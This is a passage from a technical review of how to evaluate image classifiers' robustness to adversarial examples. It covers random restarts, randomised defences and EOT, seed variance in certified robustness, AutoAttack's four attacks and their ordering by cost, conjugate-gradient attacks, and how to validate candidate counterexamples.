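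ODI increased the average distance between score lists to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the diversity comes from the random weights, not from following a gradient. Tashiro and colleagues compared uniform starts with ODI, using 20 restarts of PGD for each. They shortened the ODI attacks by two steps so that both methods used the same amount of computation.

| Network | Accuracy with uniform starts | Accuracy with ODI |
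|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 43.5% | 42.3% |

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helps less on MNIST because that network has fewer nonlinear transformations. This explanation fits poorly with Gowal and colleagues' finding that the same group's MNIST network is far from linear around the test images.

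On CIFAR-10, 20 restarts of 150 steps with ODI reduced accuracy to 44.00%. That takes 3,000 gradients per image, while MultiTargeted needed 180,000 to reach almost the same figure. ODI uses the scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it, but it can't help if the gradients of those scores are uninformative.

### The chance that a restart succeeds

Let p be the probability that one run from a random start finds a counterexample for a given input. The start determines the rest of the run, so p is the share of starts that lead to a misclassified point, weighted by how likely the attacker is to draw them. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

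1 − (1 − p)ᴿ.

To find a counterexample with at least 95% probability, an evaluator needs 5 runs if p = 0.5, 29 if p = 0.1 and 299 if p = 0.01. If p were 0.14, 20 runs would all fail about 5% of the time, so 20 failures don't rule out a value that high. Even when the box contains a counterexample, p is zero for a particular attack if no start leads the attack to one, and more restarts of that attack won't help.

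The value of p differs between inputs because the loss surface differs from box to box. If an image is close to a wrong class, the attack may succeed from any start. Another image's box may contain only a small region of misclassified points, which the attack reaches from only a few starts.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran PGD 10,000 times on individual MNIST images. They plotted each run's final cross-entropy alongside the threshold log 10, above which a ten-class network must misclassify the image. For some images, the loss passed the threshold only when PGD began from a good starting point.

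Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) also show that p varies, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They attacked a network with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and makes gradients unreliable. They restricted the search to between one and six directions around each image, within a Euclidean ball, so that they could also check a grid of points. PGD found 63% of the known vulnerable images with one run, 86% with 10 and 91% with 20.

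If p had been 0.63 for every vulnerable image, ten runs would have found more than 99.99% of them. Many of the remaining images must have had a much lower p. On an undefended network, one run found 92% and ten runs found all of them.

### Worst case and average

Suppose a test set has 100 inputs. For 60 of them no counterexample exists, 20 fall on every run, and 20 fall with p = 0.1. The true robust accuracy is 60%. After one run, the expected number of unbroken inputs is

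60 + 20 × 0.9 = 78.

If 60 of 100 test inputs withstand every run, 20 break with probability 0.1 on each independent run, and 20 always break, then the result depends on how the runs are combined. When an input counts as broken once any run breaks it, the expected number of unbroken inputs after R runs is 60 + 20 × 0.9ᴿ. Averaging the accuracies of the separate runs instead gives an expected accuracy of 78%, regardless of the number of runs.

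| Runs per input | Average accuracy of the runs | Accuracy when any successful run counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 78.0% | 60.1% |

Averaging over runs overstates robustness because one counterexample shows that the model is not robust at that input, even if the other runs fail to find one. The average can also look deceptively precise, since over ten runs its standard error would be about 0.4 points even though it is 18 points too high.

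Reporting only the run with the lowest accuracy hardly helps, because each run breaks a different few of the difficult inputs. In this case that run, out of ten, would still leave about 76% of the inputs unbroken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend choosing the best attack for each image first and then averaging over images, and the same order applies to restarts.

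Error bars are still useful if they show the variation between repeats of the whole procedure, including restarts. Tashiro and colleagues ran their 20-restart attack three times on the CIFAR-10 network and reported an accuracy of 44.45% ± 0.02%. Each of the three accuracies was a worst case over restarts, so averaging them doesn't undo the benefit of restarting.

Counting an input as broken if any run succeeds also saves computation, because the evaluator can drop the input after the first success. In the example, ten rounds of restarts would take about 750 runs instead of 1,000. Most of those runs would be on the 60 inputs that have no counterexample.

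### When restarts change the result

On many adversarially trained networks, restarting a strong attack makes little difference. Sriramanan and colleagues compared one run with five on Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Attack | Accuracy after one run | Accuracy after five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 49.70% | 49.37% |
| FAB | 48.50% | 48.33% |
| GAMA-PGD | 48.12% | 47.92% |
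| GAMA-FW | 48.17% | 47.97% |

Four more runs of GAMA-PGD broke only 20 more images out of 10,000. Across all ten networks in the study, the improvement ranged from 0.12 to 0.35 percentage points. A single run of GAMA-PGD was stronger than five runs of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on every network.

Five targeted runs of GAMA, one for each of the five leading wrong classes, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy further, to 47.58%. The targeted runs lowered accuracy more than five untargeted runs did on all ten networks.

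But a small improvement from five runs doesn't mean that few counterexamples remain. If a single run finds a counterexample with probability p = 0.01, five runs will find one only 4.9% of the time. On 100 such images, one run per image would break about one image, and five runs per image would break about five.

Mosbach and colleagues found a case in which restarts changed the conclusion. They tested two training methods that Kannan and colleagues had proposed as low-compute defences. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of different training images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. The test used 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3. The next table also includes networks trained with adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the scores of an image and its attacked version.

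| Training method | 40 small steps, one run | 200 large steps, one run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Against an attack with the usual settings of 40 small steps and one run, logit squeezing appears to protect 70.6% of the images. Mosbach and colleagues reduced this to 39.0% by changing the steps, and to 5.0% by also adding restarts. Without the restarts, a network with almost no robustness would have looked partly robust.

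Restarts also reversed the ranking of the two adversarially trained networks. After one run, the network trained with adversarial logit pairing was 1.1 points more accurate than the one trained without it, but after 10,000 runs it was 2.3 points less accurate, so one run was not enough to rank them. The final difference is only 23 images and comes from one network of each kind, so it doesn't show that adversarial logit pairing generally reduces robustness.

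These large gains came from networks whose loss surfaces had many local maxima. On adversarially trained networks, longer runs can be a better use of computation. Chiang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 45.21% with ten runs of 20 steps. A single run of 100 steps reduced it to 45.29% with half as many gradient computations. A sensible approach is therefore to lengthen the run until its results level off, then add restarts and record accuracy after 1, 2, 5, 10 and more. If accuracy is still falling at the last restart, the evaluator needs more restarts.

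### Defences with random layers

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, such as resizing it by a random amount, adding noise or switching off random units in the network. The same image can then be classified correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so the evaluator has to define what counts as a successful attack.

Suppose the defence misclassifies an altered image on half of its random draws. The attack succeeds 50% of the time if the rule requires an error in a single attempt, 99.9% of the time if it requires at least one error in ten attempts, and 0.1% of the time if it requires an error in all ten. Athalye and colleagues report some results under the last of these rules.

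The most lenient rule suits an attacker who can keep submitting the same image. If the defence classifies that image correctly with probability c, it does so N times in a row with probability cᴺ. A defence that is right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 attempts. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor. A deterministic defence doesn't have this weakness, because its output for a given image never changes.

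Randomness also makes each gradient noisy. Write L(x′; r) for the attack loss when the defence makes the random choices r. An attack that uses one draw per step follows the gradient of a slightly different network every time. Expectation over transformation, often shortened to EOT, instead estimates the gradient of the average loss. At each step the attacker makes k independent draws and computes

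g = (∇L(x′; r₁) + ∇L(x′; r₂) + … + ∇L(x′; rₖ)) / k.

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. PGD or Frank-Wolfe then uses the signs of g as usual.

Suppose one pixel's true average slope is 1 and the gradient noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw gives the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging ten draws gives it 85% of the time, and averaging 100 draws gives it more than 99.9% of the time. Computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, so a run of 100 steps with ten draws each requires 1,000 gradients.

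Athalye and colleagues used this method on stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly sets some units in each layer to zero. Its inventors had tested it only against attacks that took one gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, using ten draws per step and a correction for numerical instability. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten attempts.

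Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet images. The defence had kept 32.8% accuracy when its inventors attacked a small, fixed collection of resizing and padding patterns. Athalye and colleagues argue that this attack overfit those patterns. When they drew new patterns at each step, accuracy fell to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even under the strict rule.

Lucas and colleagues removed the randomness another way, by resetting the defence's seed before every prediction. They tested this on DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under Auto-PGD, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three patterns, it was the same as with fresh noise.

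Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the deterministic noise removal. The 21-point gap is harder to interpret, because fresh noise could provide some real protection or just make the attack's gradients less accurate. Repeating the comparison with more gradient draws per step would help separate these explanations.

Fixing the seed of a randomised defence also changes the classifier and its guarantees. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, and its robustness certificate is invalid if the noise is always the same. A test of the fixed version can therefore supplement a test of the random defence but not replace it.

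The evaluator should retest any point found against a randomised defence, using new random draws. If the defence errs on 1% of draws at every point, 100 checks will produce at least one error 63% of the time, even if the attack had no effect. An evaluator who saves the first misclassified point can easily count such a chance error as a success. It is safer to save the point with the highest average loss over several draws and then measure its error rate on new draws.

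### Networks trained with different seeds

The training seed controls choices such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Changing it produces a different network, so it can't improve the robustness estimate for an existing one. The seed matters when someone claims that a training method, and not just one trained network, is robust.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in this seed, stopping each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove robustness on the first 100 test images. The table gives the share of images for which it succeeded.

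| L-infinity radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

In their comparison with earlier work, Le and Cao report a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. Test accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, so checking it would not have revealed these differences.

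The figures cover only four-layer ResNets trained with ordinary cross-entropy, without adversarial training or any other method designed to make them robust. The radii are about a fortieth of the 0.3 usually used for MNIST.

They also fall where the share of certified images changes fastest, by roughly 30 points for each 0.001 of radius. Two networks could therefore differ by 30 points even if one loses its certificates at a radius only 0.001 larger than the other. The networks' robustness varies much less when measured as a distance than as a share of images at one radius.

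The certified share also differs from robust accuracy. An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, even if no counterexample exists, so some of the variation may come from how easy each network is to verify. The verifier checks whether the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, regardless of whether it is correct, but this makes almost no difference at 99.4% accuracy.

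It could matter more for Le and Cao's other task, detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Those networks were only about 84% accurate, so some of the certified predictions may have been wrong. The standard deviation of the certified share ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the radius.

The MNIST differences don't seem to depend on the particular images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks' certified shares on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.311, so a network that did well on one half often did not on the other. Fifty images are too few to reliably measure differences of about six points, which may partly explain the low correlation.

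Le and Cao also collected 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points. None gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao argue that differences between seeds could be larger than the improvements. That is a good reason to train several networks with each method, but it doesn't show that the improvements are due to chance, because networks trained for robustness may vary much less between seeds than the ordinary networks in Le and Cao's study.

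The spread across training seeds does not measure how strong the attack was. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained a network to guide four agents across a small grid, then altered each agent's observations within an L-infinity limit. Under the most damaging of 21 attack settings, 77.5% of agents reached their goals, with a spread of 6.0 points across three fine-tuning seeds. PGD used one random start and no restarts, so stronger attacks might lower the result for all three networks by more than that spread.

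## Combining attacks that fail on different inputs

A restart changes only the point from which an attack begins, so each further run tends to break fewer new inputs. If a single run breaks an input with probability p, the probability that R runs fail and the next one succeeds is

p(1 − p)ᴿ.

Adding these probabilities over the test set gives the expected number of inputs that run R + 1 is the first to break, and this number never rises as R grows. A different attack has its own p for each input and may often succeed on inputs where the original attack always fails.

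### What can differ between attacks

An evaluator can vary seven parts of an attack.

| Part | Example of a change | Problem it can get around |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Margin loss instead of cross-entropy | The softmax saturates and the gradient vanishes |
| Target class | One run for each leading wrong class | The search climbs towards a class that never overtakes the true one |
| Optimiser | Conjugate gradients instead of PGD | The search settles at a poor local maximum |
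| Step size | Large steps that shrink during the run | Small steps never cross the box, or fixed steps cycle |
| Starting rule | ODI instead of uniform noise | All the starts give almost the same class scores |
| Use of gradients | Random search | The gradients are zero or misleading |
| Source model | Points found on another network | This network's own gradients are misleading |

Changing one part of an attack can lower the measured accuracy far more than rerunning it with another random seed. In Croce and Hein's tests, five runs of Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss left a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang with 48.41% accuracy. Nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class, left it with 35.93%. The four extra runs are unlikely to explain the 12-point difference.

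The evaluator can change the source model by attacking a second network and checking whether the network under test also misclassifies the resulting points. Croce and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often misclassified points made on another such network, but ordinary networks seldom did. Points made on ordinary networks transferred well to both kinds.

### Measuring what an attack adds

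Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 inputs. A second run of A with a new seed also breaks 40, and 39 of them are the same. Attack B breaks only 35, but six of those survived both runs of A. B breaks neither of the two inputs that only one run of A broke.

| Attacks run | Inputs broken | Inputs left standing |
|---|---|---|
| A, first seed | 40 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 65 |
| A, both seeds | 41 | 59 |
| A, first seed, and B | 46 | 54 |
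| A, both seeds, and B | 47 | 53 |

An attack's marginal contribution to a set of attacks is the number of inputs that only it breaks. Here B contributes six and each run of A contributes one, so B adds more than the extra seed for A, even though B is weaker alone.

The accuracy under the whole set is 53%. Averaging the three separate accuracies would give about 62%, which is too high for the same reason that an average over restarts is. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging over attacks.

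When attacks are similar, their individual contributions understate their combined contribution. Each run of A contributes only one input, but removing both would lose 12 and leave only the 35 that B breaks. An evaluator who wants to shorten a set of attacks should therefore drop one at a time and recalculate the contributions after each removal.

Low overlap alone does not make an attack useful. The two runs of A share 39 of the 41 inputs that either one breaks (95%), while B shares 29 of 47 (62%) with the two runs of A together. An attack that broke only five inputs, all of which A also broke, would have an overlap of 12% but add no newly broken inputs.

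With 100 inputs, these differences could be due to chance. B and the extra seed each added some inputs that the other did not, seven in total. If they were equally useful, each of the seven would be equally likely to come from either, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A split of 60 to 10 on 1,000 inputs would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison should also give B and the extra seed the same amount of computation.

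Published results often give only the total number of inputs each attack breaks. If attack B breaks more inputs than attack A, the difference between their totals is the minimum number that B breaks and A misses. If B breaks fewer, the totals alone aren't enough to tell whether B breaks any inputs that A misses.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a varied set of attacks with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

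1. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. One run of 100 steps removes the inputs that are easy to break.
2. APGD-T is Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which helps when the scores saturate or the leading wrong class is a dead end.
3. FAB-T also takes 100 steps for each of nine target classes, but it searches for the nearest misclassified point instead of the highest loss within the box.
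4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes without using gradients, which helps when the gradients are useless.

Each attack runs only on the inputs that earlier attacks failed on. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the result is the worst case over the attacks for each input.

At each step, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) treats the gap between the true class's score and the target's, s_y − s_t, as a linear function of the image and calculates the smallest change that would close it. Without limits on pixel values, this change would move every pixel by the radius estimated earlier for reaching a target class, (s_y − s_t)/G, where G measures how steeply the gap changes.

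If that distance is larger than ε, a PGD attack must stop at the edge of the ball, but FAB moves to the new point and computes another gradient there. Its steps are also biased towards the original image. Whenever it reaches a misclassified point, it moves part of the way back towards the original and searches for a closer one. FAB succeeds if the closest misclassified point it finds is within ε of the original.

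Multiplying all the scores by 10 also multiplies G by 10, so FAB's steps stay the same. This is why FAB can work on models whose scores saturate cross-entropy. On the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE and 40.73% under FAB-T.

The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each step, which takes too much computation and memory for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted version. Croce and Hein leave FAB out when they test randomised defences, because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the network's output can make the classification correct again.

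Square Attack starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, with each change equal to ε or −ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets the changes inside it to ε or −ε, choosing the sign separately for each colour channel. It keeps the new image only if the loss improves. The squares are large at first and shrink during the run. Since the attack needs only the network's scores, it can make progress where the gradient is zero, provided larger changes still affect the scores.

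### AutoAttack's results on published defences

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for L-infinity robustness and six for L2 robustness. Robust accuracy fell more than 10 percentage points below the reported value for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The largest drop was for an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of every model except one by Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. The original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

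The next table gives the accuracies of six of the models, in percent. The last column is the accuracy that the original paper reported.

| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
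| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jang, MNIST | 98.47 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 | 94.61 |

Every attack in the set does badly on at least one model. APGD-CE fails almost completely on the Pang model. FAB-T doesn't break any images on the Xiao model, which uses the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Square Attack is weak on the Chan model but is the strongest attack on the Xiao and Jang models.

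Croce and Hein combine attacks because some fail badly on particular models, and because attacks that succeed on similar numbers of images can succeed on different ones. Their results suggest that the first reason matters more. On 15 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models they tested at radius 8/255 or 0.031, the full set of attacks lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points beyond the best single attack. The difference exceeded one point on only five models, and the largest was 2.17 points, on the Wang and Zhang model.

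However, an evaluator can't know in advance which attack will be best. Across all 49 models, using APGD-T alone would have overestimated accuracy by up to 13.8 points compared with the full set of attacks. Using one of the others alone would have overestimated it by up to 60.8 points for FAB-T, 88.6 for Square Attack and 89.5 for APGD-CE.

AutoAttack's results vary little between random seeds. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of the accuracy never exceeded 0.018 points. *Square Attack* (2019) reports a similar test of its attack alone, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over ten seeds on an adversarially trained MNIST model.

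But a stable figure can still be far too high. On the Xiao model, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one and reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The extra restarts probably helped because a single random search had only a modest chance of succeeding on many of the images. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

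### Whether PGD and Frank-Wolfe are diverse

PGD and Frank-Wolfe both follow the signs of the gradient, so both are likely to fail when the gradient is misleading. On adversarially trained networks, where the signs change little during a run, the two methods also tend to approach the same corner of the L-infinity ball.

The available evidence also suggests that PGD and Frank-Wolfe attacks add little to each other. GAMA-PGD and GAMA-FW gave almost the same accuracy on all ten of Sriramanan and colleagues' networks. Similar accuracies don't prove that the attacks broke the same images, but on the Zhang model a second method seems unlikely to break many more. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% accuracy there with all of AutoAttack, a difference of only nine correctly classified images in 10,000 from the higher accuracy left by five runs of GAMA-PGD. The true robust accuracy could still be lower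 than both figures.

To test whether Frank-Wolfe adds more than another PGD seed would, an evaluator can run PGD with two seeds and Frank-Wolfe with one, using the same loss and number of steps. The evaluator then takes the inputs that the first PGD run failed to break and counts how many of them the second PGD run and Frank-Wolfe each break. Unless such a test shows that Frank-Wolfe breaks more, it is safer to treat PGD and Frank-Wolfe as one kind of attack and use the remaining computation for another loss, other targets or a gradient-free search.

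### Conjugate-gradient attacks

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, changed the direction of the step itself. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) uses Auto-PGD's rule for the step size, but combines the new gradient g_k with the previous direction d_{k−1}:

d_k = g_k + β_k d_{k−1}

β_k = ⟨g_k, g_k − g_{k−1}⟩ / ⟨d_{k−1}, g_{k−1} − g_k⟩

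Each pixel then moves according to the sign of d_k. If a pixel's slope is 1 and its previous direction was −0.5, β = 1 gives a new direction of 0.5, so the pixel moves up, as in PGD. With β = 5 the new direction is −1.5, so the pixel moves down, against its current slope. Such moves can take the attack away from a local maximum where PGD would get stuck.

In a comparison on 64 robust models, using the margin loss and five runs of 100 steps for each attack, ACG found adversarial examples for more images than Auto-PGD on all but one model. On about three quarters of the models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD.

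On the Hendrycks CIFAR-100 model, changing the attack helped more than repeating it. One run of Auto-PGD succeeded on 69.28% of the test images, and five runs succeeded on 69.50%. One run of ACG succeeded on 69.97%, so of the 10,000 test images, it must have broken at least 47 that all five Auto-PGD runs missed. A run of each attack takes about the same time. On another model, five runs of Auto-PGD took 22 minutes and one run of ACG took seven.

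Yamamura and colleagues also developed a Diversity Index to measure how widely an attack's search points are spread. They found that ACG searched more widely than Auto-PGD. The wrong class with the highest score changed more often during ACG's runs, so a single run could explore several target classes.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) defines output diversity as the variation in this leading wrong class. It reports that β sometimes reached about 500, so the previous direction outweighed the new gradient and the attack kept moving the same way. A revised attack, ReACG, recalculates large values of β from normalised gradients and postpones the first step-size check from 22% to 43% of the run.

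ReACG, a conjugate-gradient attack, gave the lowest accuracy on 28 of 30 models with the DLR loss and on 25 with the margin loss. With the margin loss, the ten ImageNet models were between 0.46 and 0.96 percentage points less accurate under ReACG than under Auto-PGD. But Auto-PGD was the strongest attack with the margin loss on all three models by Bai and colleagues, which combine two networks. An evaluator should therefore use a conjugate-gradient attack in addition to Auto-PGD, not as a replacement for it.

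Output diversity and success increased together in the experiments, but ReACG also changed the search direction and the step schedule, so the results don't establish that diversity caused the improvement. Variation in the leading wrong class during a run also doesn't show that an attack breaks inputs that others miss, which can only be established by comparing the inputs each attack breaks.

### Automating the choice of attacks

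*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) uses machine learning to design the optimiser. Adding this optimiser to PGD with the margin loss lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 0.15 points on four CIFAR-10 defences. The gains were consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points over repeated runs, but changing the loss lowers accuracy much more on many models.

An evaluator can also automate the search for a good set of attacks. The simplest procedure runs every candidate attack on a small sample and picks the one that breaks the most inputs per unit of computation. It then removes those inputs and chooses again from the remaining attacks. In the example with attacks A and B, if all runs take the same amount of computation, this procedure picks A first, then B because it breaks six new inputs, and then the second seed of A.

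The best set of attacks for one model may not suit another. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already be overfitted to the few models that most papers test on. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the two strongest attacks on the public leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard therefore starts with AutoAttack and also records any other attack that gives a lower accuracy. For some models, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack gave a slightly lower accuracy.

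### Recent comparisons of PGD with a varied set

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a defence called A3, which rescales a network's internal activations, with several earlier modules of the same kind. All the networks in the table are adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

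| Added defence | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 49.45% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| FPCM | 49.92% | 48.22% | 49.44% | 46.14% |
| FTA2C | 52.03% | 50.88% | 48.70% | 45.42% |
| A3 | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Extending PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the A3 network's accuracy by 1.65 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 9.73. The benefit of adding A3 shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack, though A3 still has the highest accuracy. CIFS appears to help under both lengths of PGD but has lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the network with no added defence. The accuracy ranking of FTA2C and FPCM also reverses between PGD and AutoAttack.

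Some recent evaluations still rely on similar attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites AutoAttack's results on published defences but tests its own classifiers with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All three depend on gradients, so misleading gradients could make them all fail. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it would be a useful check on the paper's best MNIST model, which kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20.

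### Putting the attacks in order of cost

As with MultiTargeted, the compute needed to attack one input is roughly steps × restarts × targets. This gives the following budgets for AutoAttack.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Targets | Total per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 gradient steps |
| APGD-T | 100 | 1 | 9 | 900 gradient steps |
| FAB-T | 100 | 1 | 9 | 900 gradient steps |
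| Square | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 queries without gradients |

Queries and steps take different amounts of time, so the evaluator should also time each attack on a few inputs. A query is faster than a gradient step because it doesn't need a backward pass. A FAB step is slower than an Auto-PGD step because it also estimates the smallest change to the input that would reach the decision boundary.

Passing on only the survivors makes the order matter. Suppose attack A costs a per input and breaks a share r_A of the inputs, while B costs b and breaks r_B. Running A first costs a + (1 − r_A)b per input on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − r_B)a. A should therefore go first if

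r_A/a > r_B/b.

Of two attacks, the one that breaks more inputs per unit of compute should run first, regardless of how many inputs both attacks break. With more than two attacks, the evaluator can apply the rule again to the inputs that survive each attack, although this doesn't always give the order that uses the least compute.

The next table applies the rule to APGD-CE and APGD-T on three of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models. It gives the average number of gradient steps per test image, assuming every run uses its full budget and the attacks skip images the network already misclassifies.

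| Model | APGD-CE first | APGD-T first |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 490 | 829 |
| Zhang and Xu | 733 | 850 |
| Pang | 899 | 842 |

On the Mądry model, APGD-CE breaks almost as many images as APGD-T with a ninth of the gradient steps, so running it first saves 41% of the steps. On the Zhang and Xu model, APGD-CE is much weaker than APGD-T but still worth running first. On the Pang model, it breaks so few images that running APGD-T first takes fewer steps.

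The order of the attacks changes how much compute the evaluation takes but not the final accuracy, apart from random variation. It also affects how useful each attack appears, because later attacks never run on the inputs that earlier ones broke. To measure each attack's marginal contribution, the evaluator has to run every attack on every input in a sample.

Even with this saving, a full evaluation can take hours. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack, running on one graphics processor, took 11.8 hours for a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network tested on 5,000 images. Less robust networks take less time because fewer inputs reach the later attacks.

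Shorter versions can be useful during development. For one analysis, Croce and colleagues ran only APGD-T with three targets and 20 steps, which is 60 gradient steps per image. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. Similarly, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes using APGD-CE and APGD-T on 128 images for quick checks and all four attacks on 1,024 images for detailed ones. With 128 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 4.4 points, so the quick check can detect only large changes and would also have missed the weakness of the Xiao model that only Square Attack exposed.

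## Confirming a candidate counterexample and using it with a verifier

Whichever attack produced it, a returned point is only a candidate. The attack computed its margin during a long run, often in a large batch and at a precision chosen for speed, and a small mistake in the set-up can put the point outside the feasible box. A separate program should therefore confirm each candidate by checking, in this order, that:

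1. the network classifies the original image correctly;
2. every coordinate of the candidate lies within ε of the original and inside the valid input range;
3. the candidate still lies in the box after saving and, if the attacker has to supply an ordinary image file, after rounding to 8-bit pixels;
4. a fresh forward pass on the saved point, in the precision of the deployed network, gives a wrong class;
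5. the margin satisfies a rule for ties and tiny margins that the evaluator fixed in advance.

If the network already gets the original wrong, counting the image as a successful attack would only inflate the attack's success rate.

The distance check should use the original pixel units. Many networks first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the pixel becomes a change of 32/255 in the network's input. An attack that applies the limit of 8/255 after this step searches a box only a quarter as wide as intended.

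Rounding can also push a point just outside the box. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 8/255 to a pixel can give a result that is too large by a few hundred-millionths. If the check allows a small tolerance, it may accept a counterexample just outside the box even though the network is robust inside it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, no longer allows any tolerance on inputs for this reason. An evaluator can avoid borderline points by shrinking the attack's box by a millionth on every side.

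Mistakes in saving counterexamples can invalidate many good candidates. In the 2026 competition, a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples for one entrant, Agate, made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, and its final score was zero.

### A counterexample that rounding removes

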